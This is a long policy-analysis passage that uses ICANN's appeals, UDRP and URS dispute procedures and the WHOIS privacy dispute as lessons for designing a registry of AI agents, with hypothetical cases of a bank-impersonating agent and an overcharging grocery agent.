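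An appeals process copied from ICANN's might not hear a complaint about a mistaken delisting, because an employee who followed the procedure but misread one identifier may have broken no bylaw. ICANN rarely faces this problem because it leaves the suspension of domain names to registrars and registry operators, whose conduct its Independent Review Process (IRP) does not cover. An agent registry's rules would need to allow delisting only when the facts justify it, so that a factual mistake is itself a ground for appeal.

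Speed matters even more. A claimant against ICANN can ask an emergency arbitrator to suspend a decision until the ruling, but must show all of the following:

- It will suffer harm that no later remedy can repair.
- It is likely to win, or at least raises serious questions.
- The balance of hardship tips "decidedly" in its favor.

The translators could probably meet the first two conditions, because the arbitrators can't award damages to make up for lost trade. The third is harder to meet, because the registry would point to the customers a real fraudster might cheat. The bylaws also set no deadline for the emergency arbitrator. DotConnectAfrica requested interim relief on 28 March 2014 and got it 45 days later, on 12 May. If the translators had to wait that long, they would have been out of money for almost three weeks when relief came.

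ICANN has a faster internal procedure, called reconsideration, in which a board committee looks at a decision again. In urgent cases the committee can make a recommendation in about two weeks. But the urgent deadline runs from the publication of a board resolution, and a routine delisting would not have one. The reviewers also belong to the organisation that made the decision. Members of one of ICANN's policy councils complained in 2024 that ICANN dismisses almost all such requests, according to Domain Incite.

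An agent registry should have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer within perhaps two days, and restore the entry if it can't. Swindlers would appeal too, so the reviewer should also be able to restore an entry partially. The translators' agent, for example, could go back to work while banks held its customers' payments until the hearing. The translators would be short of cash but would keep their customers, and a swindler under the same terms would collect nothing. Suspending a decision can also hurt outsiders, as the African Union complained when the arbitration kept .africa out of use.

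A full ruling would have to arrive within about three weeks to save the company. That is realistic for a case of mistaken identity, because the reviewer would need to check only a few logs and identifiers. Missing ICANN's deadline has no consequence, but here the entry should stay up if the reviewer is late through no fault of the company.

ICANN pays for the arbitrators, which is worth copying, but under its rules a small company could win and still be ruined by its own legal bill. Susan Payne, who represents trademark interests at ICANN, said that other organised groups there had declined to join a reconsideration request because none of them had the money. The translators should pay a small fee and, if they win, get it back along with reasonable legal costs up to a fixed limit.

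The registry couldn't afford ICANN's version either. If it listed a million agents, delisted 1% of them a year and a tenth of those owners appealed, it would face 1,000 appeals a year. At the price of the .africa arbitration, those appeals would cost $408 million, more than twice ICANN's yearly income. Becky Burr, then on ICANN's board, worried that even ICANN's process invites overuse, because any disappointed bidder for a contract could start a case. One reviewer should decide most delisting appeals from documents, and three arbitrators should decide the few that raise a difficult point.

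The reviewer also needs the power to order the registry to relist the agent. Sending the case back to the registry makes little sense when the only question is whether it removed the right agent. Banks and shops may have copied the delisting into their own systems, so the registry should have to tell them about the correction. The registry should also compensate the company for lost income, perhaps for up to 30 days, because unlimited liability could make it reluctant to remove real fraudsters.

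A new registry could avoid two problems that arose in ICANN's cases. GCCIX lost because it had no valid company registration. A delisted firm may go out of business because it was delisted, so its owners or creditors should be able to continue the appeal. DotConnectAfrica could not have its claims heard in court because of what it had said in arbitration, so the registry should state from the start whether an owner who appeals can still sue.

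It also matters who chooses the reviewers and who writes their rules. The twelve members of ICANN's Standing Panel include one African and nobody from Asia or Latin America, according to Domain Incite, so the company in Lima might wonder how well they would understand its business. The same outlet reported in January 2024 that Jones Day, which defends ICANN in these cases, would draft the revised rules for those cases.

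ICANN protects its appeals process well. When it began awarding grants from the proceeds of its domain auctions, its board proposed a bylaw that would have made it easier to exempt future programs from that process. Almost every community group objected, and because the change needed the Empowered Community's approval, the board limited the exemption to those grants. Requiring outside approval matters because a registry board that could abolish appeals by its own vote would be most tempted to do so just after losing one.

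## Whether arbitration like the UDRP could settle disputes over agents

Most complaints to an agent registry would probably concern somebody's agent rather than the registry's own decisions. A bank might find an agent using its name, or a shopper might think an agent had overcharged her. ICANN adopted the UDRP in 1999 to deal with cybersquatting, in which people register other companies' trademarks as domain names. Some engineers who want to identify agents through the DNS see the UDRP as one advantage of doing so.

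### How a complaint works

Suppose a Canadian company believes that someone in Vietnam has registered its trademark as a .com name. A lawsuit would raise questions about which country's courts could hear it, and a Canadian judgment might be hard to enforce in Vietnam. The UDRP avoids these problems through the chain of contracts under ICANN. Everyone who registers a name with a generic ending accepts the policy in the registration agreement, and the registrar carries out the decision by changing a database entry, so nobody has to find the registrant or seize anything.

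ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026), which contains the policy and some draft amendments, requires the complainant to prove three things:

- The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
- The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
- The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

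Examples of bad faith include registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark's owner at a profit, or to attract customers who confuse the name with the trademark. Registrants can defend themselves by showing that they were using the name for a genuine business before they heard of the dispute, that people commonly know them by it, or that they use it fairly and non-commercially. Many businesses can honestly share a word like "delta", the name of both an airline and a maker of taps.

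The complainant chooses one of several dispute providers that ICANN has approved. The largest is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, followed by Forum, an American company that used to be the National Arbitration Forum. The provider appoints one or three panellists, who normally decide from documents without a hearing. Most of the deadlines come from ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026):

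| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Registrar locks the name and gives the provider the registrant's details | 2 business days |
| Provider sends the complaint to the registrant | 3 days after the complainant pays |
| Registrant responds | 20 days |
| Provider appoints a single panellist | 5 days |
| Panellist decides | 14 days |
| Provider sends out the decision | 3 business days |
| Registrar waits, in case the registrant sues | 10 business days |

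A UDRP case takes about nine weeks if everyone uses all the time allowed. The registrar must lock the domain name before telling the registrant about the complaint, so that the registrant can't transfer the name to someone else. The name still works while it is locked.

WIPO charged $1,500 for one panellist and $4,000 for three in a case covering up to five domain names, according to CircleID's *8 facts about 3 member panels in UDRP cases* (2016). The complainant pays the fee, but the two sides split it if the complainant chose a single panellist and the registrant asks for three. A panel can only cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant. It can't award damages or legal costs.

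Either side can also take the dispute to court, before or after the panel's ruling. If the registrant sues within the ten business days, the registrar doesn't carry out the ruling while the case is pending. The complainant must agree in advance to the jurisdiction of the courts at either the registrar's head office or the registrant's address. A court can consider the dispute afresh and reach a different result. In 2003, an American appeals court let a company keep barcelona.com after a WIPO panel had awarded it to Barcelona's city council. But an English court held in 2015 that losing a UDRP case did not in itself give a registrant grounds to sue, so the right to go to court is weaker in some countries.

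### The record on complaints

WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain name disputes in 2025, including some under policies similar to the UDRP for country-code endings. That was only slightly more than the 6,192 it handled in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO and Forum together decided 8,236 cases in 2025.

Complainants nearly always win. GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) reports the results for 3,015 domain names that quarter. Panels transferred 94.2% of the names, cancelled 0.7% and let registrants keep 5.1%.

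There is little doubt that most UDRP cases go undefended. Kathy Kleiman, who helped to draft the policy, told a meeting of ICANN's non-commercial members that 97.5% of registrants in 2025 had sent no response, according to the transcript, *NCSG Policy Committee Work Session (2 of 2)* (2026). Her figure may be somewhat high. If only 2.5% of registrants responded but registrants kept 5% of the names, about half of the names they kept would have belonged to people who never defended them. That could happen, because a panel is supposed to reject a weak complaint even if nobody answers it, and because some registrants hold several names.

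Many respondents who default probably have no defence. Someone who used a name for fraud, for example, has good reason not to reply. WIPO describes a 2025 case in which a disputed name was used in a fraud that nearly diverted $800,000 to a false bank account.

But Kleiman also quoted computer scientists who had used AI to study decisions from 2015 to 2025. They found that defaulters were ten times less likely to win than registrants who took part, and they identified hundreds of disputes that defaulters lost even though participants won on similar facts. Some of those defaulters might have kept their domain names if they had replied. The comparison suggests that the UDRP works badly for people who can't find a lawyer, or understand a legal notice, within 20 days. It doesn't prove that panels were unfair, because a panel can't consider a legitimate use that nobody has told it about.

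Kleiman recalled that in 1999 registrants' representatives accepted that registrants around the world could lose names without first having a hearing in a local court. In return, they got a promise that nobody would lose a name merely for failing to respond.

### One panellist or three

Providers earn fees from complaints, and complainants choose the provider, so a provider might attract more business if its panellists favoured complainants. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, tested this idea on all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001. *ICANN UDRP Study Raises Panelist Allocation Bias Concerns* (Geist, 2001) reports that complainants won just over 83% of cases decided by a single panellist, whom the provider chooses, and 60% of cases decided by three panellists, whom the two sides help to choose.

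The study also found that 90% of complainants went to the two providers where complainants won most often, according to Pinsent Masons' *Study says domain name disputes are unfair*.

Defenders of the UDRP could reply that registrants who ignore a complaint don't ask for a larger panel, so most undefended cases go to a single panellist and raise complainants' success rate there. Geist addressed this in a March 2002 newspaper column by excluding undefended cases. Complainants then won 68% of cases before one panellist and 46% before three. Undefended cases therefore help to explain why complainants win so often, but they explain almost none of the gap between the two kinds of panel, which shrank only from 23 points to 22.

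These figures could also reflect the kind of case that goes to a larger panel. A registrant who pays half the cost of one probably has a valuable name and a good defence. Complainants would then do worse before three panellists even if every panellist were impartial.

A provider could test whether panel size affects outcomes by assigning contested cases at random to one panellist or three. If the true success rates were 68% and 46%, about 80 cases in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent registry could run this test in its first year and pay for the extra panellists itself.

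Geist (2010), in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, reported an updated study by the lawyer Zak Muscovitch, which found that one panellist had handled nearly 10% of the almost 10,000 cases at the National Arbitration Forum. This doesn't show that the panellist was biased, but a provider that can send a thousand cases to one person has a lot of influence over the results. A registry could easily avoid the problem by drawing panellists at random from a public list.

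### Complaints in bad faith

Some trademark owners use the UDRP to try to take a name from someone who registered it honestly, a practice defined in ICANN's rules as reverse domain name hijacking. DomainGang's *DrivenData.com complaint backfires with Reverse Domain Name Hijacking finding* describes a complaint by DrivenData, an American data science company, against Alon Orlitsky, a professor at the University of California San Diego. Orlitsky had registered DrivenData.com in 2000, almost 14 years before the company began business. The company argued that he had acted in bad faith by renewing it after 2024. Three WIPO panellists rejected the complaint and declared it an attempted hijacking.

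That declaration was the company's only punishment. The panel had no power to fine it or make it pay any legal bills Orlitsky had. For a large company that wants a valuable name, $1,500 and some embarrassment might be a reasonable risk, especially since most registrants don't respond.

The temptation to file false complaints would be greater with agents if a complaint alone could get a rival's agent suspended. The UDRP limits the damage from such complaints by leaving the name in use until the case ends, but this also lets a fraudster keep operating for weeks.

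### A faster suspension

ICANN created a quicker procedure, Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS), for the domain endings it added from 2012. The complainant must prove the same three things as under the UDRP, but by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. The registry operator locks the name within 24 hours of receiving notice of the complaint. The registrant then has 14 days to respond, and an examiner aims to rule within three business days after that. If the complainant wins, the name stops leading to the registrant's website until the registration runs out, but the complainant doesn't get the name.

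The URS procedure takes about three weeks and costs a few hundred dollars. It also deters abusive complaints better than the UDRP does, because a complainant that files two of them can't use the URS again for a year. ICANN did not extend the URS automatically to older domain endings such as .com.

The URS works well against obvious fakes that nobody will defend. It is less useful to a trademark owner who wants permanent control of the name, because somebody else may be able to register it once the suspension ends.

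### A review promised in 2011

ICANN has never fully reviewed the UDRP, although it said in 2011 that it would. In CircleID's *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM*, the lawyer Philip Corwin recounts the delays. The GNSO Council, which manages ICANN's policy-making for generic domain endings, decided to review the newer trademark protections first. In 2023 it postponed the UDRP review by 18 months, and it later postponed it further, six months at a time. At a meeting of registries and registrars in April 2026, only one person spoke on the subject. That speaker had hoped to moderate a panel, but nobody from those companies was willing to join it.

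A February planning paper from the GNSO Council (2026) listed the review only as a potential next project. The agenda for the Council's 1 October webinar included updates on three other projects but did not mention the review.

Instead of waiting any longer, WIPO conducted its own review with the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name investors. Muscovitch, the critic of 2010, co-chaired it. Their presentation for ICANN's governments, in the GAC's *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, concludes that the policy has generally worked well and doesn't need a wholesale revision. WIPO takes no side in UDRP cases, but the association's members have long experience of defending them, so the agreement between the two makes this conclusion somewhat more credible. According to WIPO's summary (2025), the reviewers all wanted some kind of appeal within the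 UDRP but had not agreed on the details.

Corwin also considers an appeal the most useful reform, because some countries have no law under which a registrant could challenge a ruling in court. He welcomes the review as a contribution but thinks ICANN's own community has to do the work. He discloses that he helped found the association.

Kleiman objects more strongly, because WIPO was reviewing a system it helps to run. Three academics told her they had not realised their interviews with the reviewers would later count as consultation with civil society. She wants ICANN to pay for an independent study of the decisions before anyone changes the policy. Doing the study first seems sensible, since she and WIPO disagree largely about facts that a good study could establish.

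A narrower change is closer to adoption. Intergovernmental bodies such as UN agencies can claim immunity from national courts, so a registrant who loses a name to one may be unable to challenge the decision in court. The draft amendments would let the registrant take the dispute to binding arbitration, where new arbitrators would decide it afresh under the same three tests. CADE's *ICANN seeks input on dispute rules for IGOs and INGOs* (2026) reports that ICANN took comments until 10 August 2026. A summary by ICANN (2026) on 1 September did not settle the final text. An agent registry would need a similar rule if government bodies ran agents or complained about them.

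The founders of an agent registry could avoid a 15-year wait for the first review by writing its date into the registry's rules and setting aside money for an independent study.

### An agent with a bank's name

A swindler could register corvale-savings.agent and use it for an agent that offers customers of Corvale, a hypothetical bank, a better interest rate. Customers who accepted would send their savings to the swindler. Nobody runs .agent yet, but ICANN's contract will require its operator to support the UDRP and the URS.

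The bank would have little trouble meeting the three tests. It owns the trademark "Corvale", and adding the word "savings" to a bank's name makes confusion more likely. Panels usually ignore a domain name's ending when they compare the name with a trademark. But WIPO reports a 2025 case in which choosing .ai counted against the registrant because "AI" was part of the complainant's trademark.

The swindler has no legitimate interest in the name, since nobody knows the swindler as Corvale and stealing people's savings is not a genuine business. The bad faith is just as clear, because the agent attracts customers by pretending to come from their bank.

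The result would be less certain if the agent honestly compared savings accounts and told every user that it had no connection with Corvale. Its owner could then argue that it used the bank's name fairly, to describe what the agent did. A panel would have to examine what the agent told its users, which could be harder than examining a website because an agent may say something different to each person.

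Even in the easy case, the remedy would come late. If the agent deceived one customer an hour and the UDRP took its full nine weeks, the agent would deceive 1,512 customers before the bank got the name. The URS would reduce this to about 500. The bank would do better to report the fraud to the registrar, whose contract with ICANN obliges it to act against phishing. The UDRP would still be useful afterwards, because transferring the name to the bank would stop another swindler from registering it.

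The panel could not return anyone's savings. The customers could not even file the complaint themselves, because they don't own the trademark.

The swindler could also avoid the UDRP by putting the bank's name outside the registered name. In ANS, the owner of helper.example can create an agent called corvale.helper.example without going back to the registrar. A complaint against helper.example would probably fail the similarity test, because the registered name doesn't resemble the bank's trademark. Christopher Drake's random codes would prevent imitation in the identifier, but not in the readable nicknames that registrars could sell alongside it. An agent registry should therefore let trademark owners complain about any part of a name that the registry displays.

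### An agent that overcharges under its own name

A second imaginary agent, at brightcart.agent, belongs to a company that really is called Brightcart. It buys groceries for 30,000 users and promises to charge a 2% fee on each order. Over three months, it overcharges users by an average of €4 each, or €120,000 in total. The company replies that the users had told the agent to get the earliest delivery, which cost more.

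A user who filed a UDRP complaint would fail the first test, because she has no trademark that resembles "Brightcart". The company would easily pass the other two, because it trades under that name and registered it for its own business. The policy leaves all other disputes about a domain registration to the courts or any available arbitration, and this dispute isn't really about the registration.

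If an agent registry dropped the trademark test and let the user complain, she would have to pay $1,500 at WIPO's rates to try to recover €4. The panel would need her instructions, the shop's prices at the time and the agent's record of what it did, and it might have to decide whether "as soon as possible" meant "at any price". If she won, the panel could take away Brightcart's name, which would leave 30,000 people without their grocery agent without refunding anyone.

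The bogus travel agency would be equally safe from the UDRP, because it cheated the family under its own domain.

### A "universal takedown process"

Nic Williams of Infoblox, one of the backers of ANS, argued for the DNS at the ITU's workshop in March. *AI Trust & Governance With DNS* (Williams, 2026) lists an "Accepted universal domain takedown process (UDRP)" among the DNS's advantages. The examples of the two imaginary agents show that this description leaves out a lot.

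The UDRP is only partly universal. It covers every generic ending, and nearly 100 country-code endings use it or something similar. But there are about 250 two-letter country codes, and some large ones use other methods, such as Germany's .de, which leaves trademark disputes to the courts. The UDRP also covers only one type of wrongdoing, so Brightcart's users could not use it under any ending.

"Takedown" is also misleading. The name keeps working throughout the case, and in GigaLaw's figures, panels cancelled fewer than 1% of names and nearly always transferred them instead. A transfer gives trademark owners what they want but doesn't directly affect the software behind the name, so the swindler could connect the same agent to a new name that afternoon.

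Williams says on another slide that all registries support a universal process to enforce uniqueness, digital rights and acceptable use. In practice, these are separate matters. The registry's database ensures that names are unique, and registries and registrars enforce acceptable use under their own terms and their contracts with ICANN. ICANN's policy-makers are still developing the rules on abuse. In 2026 they proposed that a registrar that finds one abusive domain should have to investigate the customer's other domains, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. This would be much more help against a swindler with twenty names than twenty UDRP complaints would.

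Williams is right about "accepted", at least in the practical sense that for more than 25 years, registrars in many countries have carried out the rulings of panellists they have never met. Corwin argues that trademark infringement is rampant in blockchain naming systems because they have no registrar that can carry out a ruling. An agent registry would give up a great deal if it chose a design in which nobody could change an entry.

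### What an agent registry could reuse

The contract is the most useful part of the UDRP to copy. An agent's owner could agree to a dispute procedure when registering the agent, and the registry or registrar could carry out the result without asking a foreign court. This works for any remedy the registry controls, such as transferring an identifier, correcting the record of who is responsible for an agent, or suspending an entry.

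The UDRP's practice of publishing decisions is also worth copying. Geist could check for bias only because he could read what the panels had decided. Agent owners would also learn from published rulings what they are allowed to do.

A registry for agents would need to take more care than the UDRP does to notify owners of complaints. It might send a complaint to an address that only software reads, and the owner would then lose by default without knowing it. The registry should require a contact address that reaches a person, test it once a year and try a second channel before treating silence as a default. AI could help small owners write a response, although one panel warned in 2025, according to WIPO, that AI-written responses "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone has carefully checked them.

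Speed is a harder problem because an agent can do serious harm in the two business days a registrar is allowed for locking a name. The registry could suspend an agent immediately and hear its owner's case afterwards. Suppose a fraudulent agent would take €10,000 a day from its victims, and an honest one would lose €1,200 a day while suspended. If *p* is the chance that the agent is fraudulent, suspension prevents more loss on average than it causes when 10,000*p* > 1,200(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 11%, so the registry could reduce total losses even by suspending agents that were probably honest.

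The owners of those agents would reasonably feel that they were bearing losses for other people's safety. Courts partly solve this problem by requiring a party that wants an urgent order to deposit money in case the order turns out to be wrong. Corvale could easily deposit €25,000 to have the fake agent suspended for three weeks, and the money would go to the agent's owner if the bank was mistaken. A business that wanted to shut down a rival for the Christmas season would be more hesitant, because it could lose its deposit. If a victim could not afford the deposit, the registry would have to pay it when an independent reviewer found her evidence strong enough.

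A panel that sees only documents also has trouble settling disputed facts. Even for ordinary websites, the evidence is often incomplete. CircleID's *Capture Before the Letter* reports an analysis of 301 WIPO disputes that found large gaps in the Internet Archive's copies of the websites. An agent's conversation with a customer leaves no public copy, and the company the customer is accusing usually holds the best record.

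A receipt would help here. Before Brightcart's agent spent any money, it could send the user a signed message with the price, the fee and the instruction it was following. The user would keep a copy that the company couldn't later change. A panellist could then compare the receipt with the bank statement in a few minutes. Receipts would make overcharging much easier to prove, though the user might still claim that she never gave the instruction.

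Refunds require someone who holds the money, as the registrar holds the name in a UDRP case. Card networks already work this way across borders. When a shopper disputes a payment, her bank can reverse it under the network's rules, and the shop's bank takes the money back from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence, and the network can make the final decision. The system shares the UDRP's main strength, because every bank and shop involved has accepted the rules by contract, and it can also return people's money.

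An agent registry would probably do better to rely on such systems than to build its own. It could give the card network the agent's record and the name of its responsible party, and suspend an agent whose owner refused to pay. It could require a deposit or insurance for irreversible payments, such as those in cryptocurrency. It should also let users file a joint complaint, because a panellist's time is worth spending on Brightcart's €120,000 but not on a single user's €4.

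The most serious obstacle is the lack of an agreed body of law on agents. Countries may disagree about whether a user must pay for something an agent bought by mistake, how careful an agent must be, and whether to blame the company that built the model or the one that ran the service. By contrast, countries have coordinated their trademark laws by treaty since 1883, so UDRP panellists from Brazil and Japan start with similar ideas about what a trademark protects. The UDRP's drafters also limited it to the worst abuses and left ordinary trademark disputes to the courts.

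A registry could avoid part of this problem by writing a few narrow promises into its contract with owners. Owners could promise, for example, that their agents won't pretend to represent someone they don't or charge more than the user approved. Panellists could apply those two rules in any country without deciding whose law governed the sale. The rules would cover the false Corvale agent, and also Brightcart if its receipts showed a lower price than its users paid.

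Arbitration like the UDRP wouldn't cover an agent that booked a poor hotel, gave bad investment advice or negotiated a worse price than a careful person would have. Those complaints depend on what people can reasonably expect from an agent, and legislators and courts have hardly begun to decide that. A private panel that tried to decide it for them would be making consumer law for the whole world, with much less authority than ICANN had when it took on trademark disputes.

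## What happened when WHOIS met privacy law

Panels, courts and card networks can act against an agent's owner only if they can find out who the owner is. Until 2018, anyone could use WHOIS, the public record of who registered each domain name, to look up most registrants' names, postal addresses and telephone numbers in seconds, free of charge. Registrars now hide most of those details, and ICANN's participants have argued for more than eight years about who may see them. An agent registry would hold similar details about responsible parties and could easily lead to the same argument.

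### A directory for engineers

WHOIS began in 1982 as a directory of people who used the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet. The US defense agency that ran the network asked everyone who could send traffic across it to register a name, postal address, telephone number and e-mail address. If a computer in another city began to flood the network, an engineer could look up who looked after it and call them. Most of the people in the directory worked for universities, military contractors or the government, so it revealed little more than an office phone list would.

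The people registering domain names changed much more than the rules did. By the late 1990s, they included families, small shops and political campaigners, often registering from home. The US government's 1998 plan for ICANN called for searchable databases that would let trademark owners contact registrants in a dispute. ICANN's early contracts with registrars required them to publish the registrant's name and postal address, along with full details for an administrative contact and a technical contact. Registrars also had to sell their whole list to outsiders for at most $10,000 a year. For somebody with one website, the registrant and both contacts were usually the same person, working from home.

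Police used WHOIS to find suspects, and trademark owners used it to send warning letters and prepare complaints. Security researchers often cared more about connecting domain names to each other than about identifying people, so even false data was useful to them if it was reused. If a fraudster registered 200 names with the same invented e-mail address, one phishing site could lead researchers to the other 199.

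Spammers also read WHOIS records. For *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse* (2014), Nektarios Leontiadis and Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University registered 400 domain names with contact details they had used nowhere else. They received unwanted messages, and WHOIS was the likely source of the addresses. The experiment could not measure more serious harm, such as a stalker finding a blogger's home or a government identifying a critic abroad.

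### Paying to stay out of the directory

Registrars were selling privacy long before any law required them to provide it. In 2002 GoDaddy's founder started Domains By Proxy. A proxy service registers the domain in its own name and lets the customer use it, so WHOIS shows the service's name and address. With a privacy service, the customer remains the registrant, but WHOIS shows the service's contact details instead of the customer's. Many registrars later included one or the other for free.

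ICANN's accreditation agreement has a sensible rule for proxy services. A registrant that lets somebody else use its domain name accepts liability for harm caused by that use, unless it promptly identifies the user to anyone who presents reasonable evidence of actionable harm. DNSid has a similar rule for platforms that run agents for their customers.

The agreement is hard to enforce because a victim has not signed it and each service decides for itself what counts as reasonable evidence. In 2016, ICANN's board approved a plan to accredit these services, but volunteers were still working out how to implement it nine years later, according to GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025).

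### European regulators write to ICANN

European privacy regulators first raised concerns about WHOIS in 2000. In 2003 their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, issued a formal opinion. The Working Party accepted that somebody should be able to contact a domain name holder about a technical problem, but saw no legal ground for making private individuals publish their personal details. The regulators wrote to ICANN again in 2006 and 2012.

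Since 1995, EU law had required anyone collecting personal data to have a specific purpose and to collect no more than that purpose needed. In 2008, ICANN offered registrars a procedure for handling conflicts with national privacy law. Hardly anyone used it, and at first it was open only to registrars that had already received notice of an investigation, a lawsuit or similar action.

ICANN had little reason to act because regulators rarely punished anyone, while police, trademark owners and the US government all wanted the data to stay open. From 25 May 2018, however, a company that broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A registrar could lose its accreditation if it defied ICANN, but it now risked far larger fines than before if it obeyed.

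ICANN had two years' notice of the deadline but still had no replacement policy in early 2018. It asked the regulators for more time, which they did not grant. On 17 May, eight days before the deadline, ICANN's board adopted emergency rules known as the Temporary Specification.

### What the emergency rules hid

Under the emergency rules, registrars still collected all the same data but removed most personal details from public view. Anyone could still see the registrant's organisation (if any), state or province, and country, and could contact the registrant through a web form or anonymous e-mail address. Registrars also had to give "reasonable access" to anyone whose legitimate interest outweighed the registrant's privacy. The rules gave little detail on what such a person had to prove or how soon the registrar had to decide.

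ICANN let registrars hide more data than the GDPR required. The GDPR protects living people, but registrars could also hide companies' contact details. The law applies mainly to businesses in the EU and to people there, but registrars could hide data about registrants anywhere in the world.

The registrars' caution was understandable. A company's entry often contains an employee's name, and it would be expensive for a registrar with ten million domain names to work out which of its customers are people. A registrar also risks a fine if it publishes something by mistake, whereas the harm from hiding something by mistake falls on others.

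The consulting firm Interisle measured the result in its *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021). Registrars or registry operators had hidden the registrant's details for 57.3% of generic domain names, and another 29.2% were behind proxy services. Outsiders therefore couldn't identify the registrant of 86.5% of names, up from about 24% before the emergency rules. Interisle estimated that only 11.5% of names belonged to people the GDPR protected, so the 57.3% was about five times what that law required.

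Interisle's researchers work closely with the anti-phishing industry, which wants more access to WHOIS data. They also had to judge who was a protected person when many of the details were hidden, and they considered only the GDPR, although other countries have privacy laws too. The true ratio may well be lower than five. But an academic study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing supports the same conclusion. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (2021), by Chaoyi Lu and colleagues, analysed 1.2 billion WHOIS records from a two-year period. More than 85% of the large providers of WHOIS data hid European records on a large scale, and more than 60% also hid records from outside Europe.

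So the law explains only part of the loss. Much of the rest came from registrars choosing the cheaper and safer option ICANN had given them, and from proxy services that existed well before the GDPR.

### ICANN sues a registrar in Bonn

EPAG, a German registrar owned by Tucows, told ICANN that it would go on collecting registrants' details but would stop asking for separate administrative and technical contacts. On the day the GDPR took effect, ICANN asked a court in Bonn to order EPAG to keep collecting the contacts.

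The court refused ICANN's request within a week, concluding that ICANN had not shown a need for the extra data. EPAG would still know the registrant, who was the person responsible for the name. ICANN had also always allowed people to enter the same details for all three roles, so domain names evidently worked without separate contacts.

ICANN also compared WHOIS to public trademark registers, which list trademark owners openly. The judges replied that those registers were based on international agreements, while WHOIS was not. A private agent registry could face the same problem, because a contract can require an owner to hand over personal data but can't supply the legal authority that a statute or treaty gives a public register.

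ICANN appealed to the higher court in Cologne, which rejected its request in August 2018 and again in September. The court found that ICANN had not shown it would suffer serious harm by waiting for a full trial, so it did not need to interpret the GDPR. ICANN never got the clear ruling it wanted on how much data it could demand. Its permanent policy later dropped the administrative contact and made the technical contact optional, which was close to what EPAG had proposed.

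### Whether investigations suffered

People who investigate online crime say that losing WHOIS has badly hurt their work. In 2018 two industry groups, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and M3AAWG, surveyed investigators and companies that fight online abuse. Most of the 327 respondents reported slower or less complete investigations. A second survey in 2021, with 277 respondents, had similar results.

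The respondents know the work better than anyone, and the point about connecting a fraudster's domains is convincing. But people annoyed by the change had more reason to answer, and the surveys recorded respondents' impressions. Both groups were also campaigning for more access to WHOIS data.

Recorded Future, a company that sells information about online threats, compared spam levels before the GDPR took effect and three months afterwards, and found no increase. This is weak evidence too, because spammers may need longer than three months to change their habits. Spam levels also don't measure how long it takes to trace a particular fraudster.

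A better study would compare similar crimes from before and after May 2018, measuring the time from the first report to the day a registrar disabled the domain name or police identified a suspect.

Digital rights groups and non-commercial users at ICANN reply that serious criminals give false details or use stolen identities, so open records mostly expose honest people. Police can get a court order for the registrar's data, including payment records, which are often better evidence than anything in WHOIS. The American ending .us supports part of this argument, because public records did little to deter phishers there when nobody properly checked who was registering. It kept registrants' details public and banned proxy services, yet Interisle's own phishing research in 2023 found it among the endings phishers used heavily.

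The reply works less well across borders, where a court order can take months. It also doesn't address how the researchers used repeated false details to connect domain names. A registrar could make some of those connections itself, because it can see a customer's whole account, and ICANN's proposed rule would require it to check an abusive customer's other domains. But no registrar can see the names that the same fraudster holds with other registrars.

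### A central system that nobody built

ICANN's community designed the System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD) so that people with a good reason to see the data registrars were going to hide could ask for it. It would have checked who was asking, taken requests in a standard form, and passed most of them to the registrar for a decision. A few simple kinds of request could have received an automatic answer.

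The design reached ICANN's board in October 2020, according to the GNSO Council's *Non-Adopted SSAD Recommendations*. In January 2022 ICANN's staff estimated that the system would cost $20 million to $27 million to build. The estimated running cost ranged from about $14 million a year, assuming 25,000 users and 100,000 annual requests, to $107 million, assuming 3 million users and 12 million annual requests. Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt* gives only the highest figure.

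Nobody knew which forecast was right, so ICANN's board postponed its decision while the organization built a simpler system and counted its users.

### The request service

The Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) opened as a two-year pilot on 28 November 2023. It is a free web form that forwards a request to the registrar, which decides whether to reveal any data. Registrars could choose whether to take part.

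By the end of the pilot, people had submitted just over 3,700 requests, ICANN (2026) reports. That is about 1,850 a year, or less than 2% of the lowest forecast for SSAD. Figures in the GNSO report, which run to June 2025, show where people dropped out:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Domain names looked up | 32,690 |
| Names the service could handle | 8,056 |
| Requests submitted | 3,264 |
| Requests approved in full | 837 |

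Most of the failed look-ups were for domain endings the service didn't cover, such as country codes (13,528), or for names at registrars that had not joined (7,812). Some people never meant to submit a request, so the drop from 32,690 to 837 overstates how many left disappointed.

Domain Brief reports that registrars had closed 3,337 requests by the end of the pilot, approving 29%, denying 61% and partly approving 1%. The other 9% were for data that was already public. ICANN reports lower shares, 26% approved and 55% denied, apparently because it divides by all requests, including those still open.

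A reply that the data was "publicly available" was often less helpful than it sounds, because the public entry might name only a proxy service. Registrars had no duty to reveal the customer behind a proxy, even when they owned the proxy service. The GNSO committee that oversaw the pilot knew of only two registrars that revealed these customers through RDRS.

Registrars could give several reasons for a denial. They cited a legal bar on disclosure 651 times and an incomplete request 639 times. More than half of all the reasons they gave were incomplete requests, other corrections the requestor needed to make, or breaches of the service's terms. Better forms and clearer instructions might therefore have helped many requestors, though test requests sent in the first weeks also raised the number of denials.

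Half of the approved requests took two days or less, but a few slow ones raised the average to almost eight days. Denials took longer, with a median of four days and an average of more than sixteen. One denial in ten took at least 54 days, so a victim with a weak or badly written request could wait nearly two months to be turned down.

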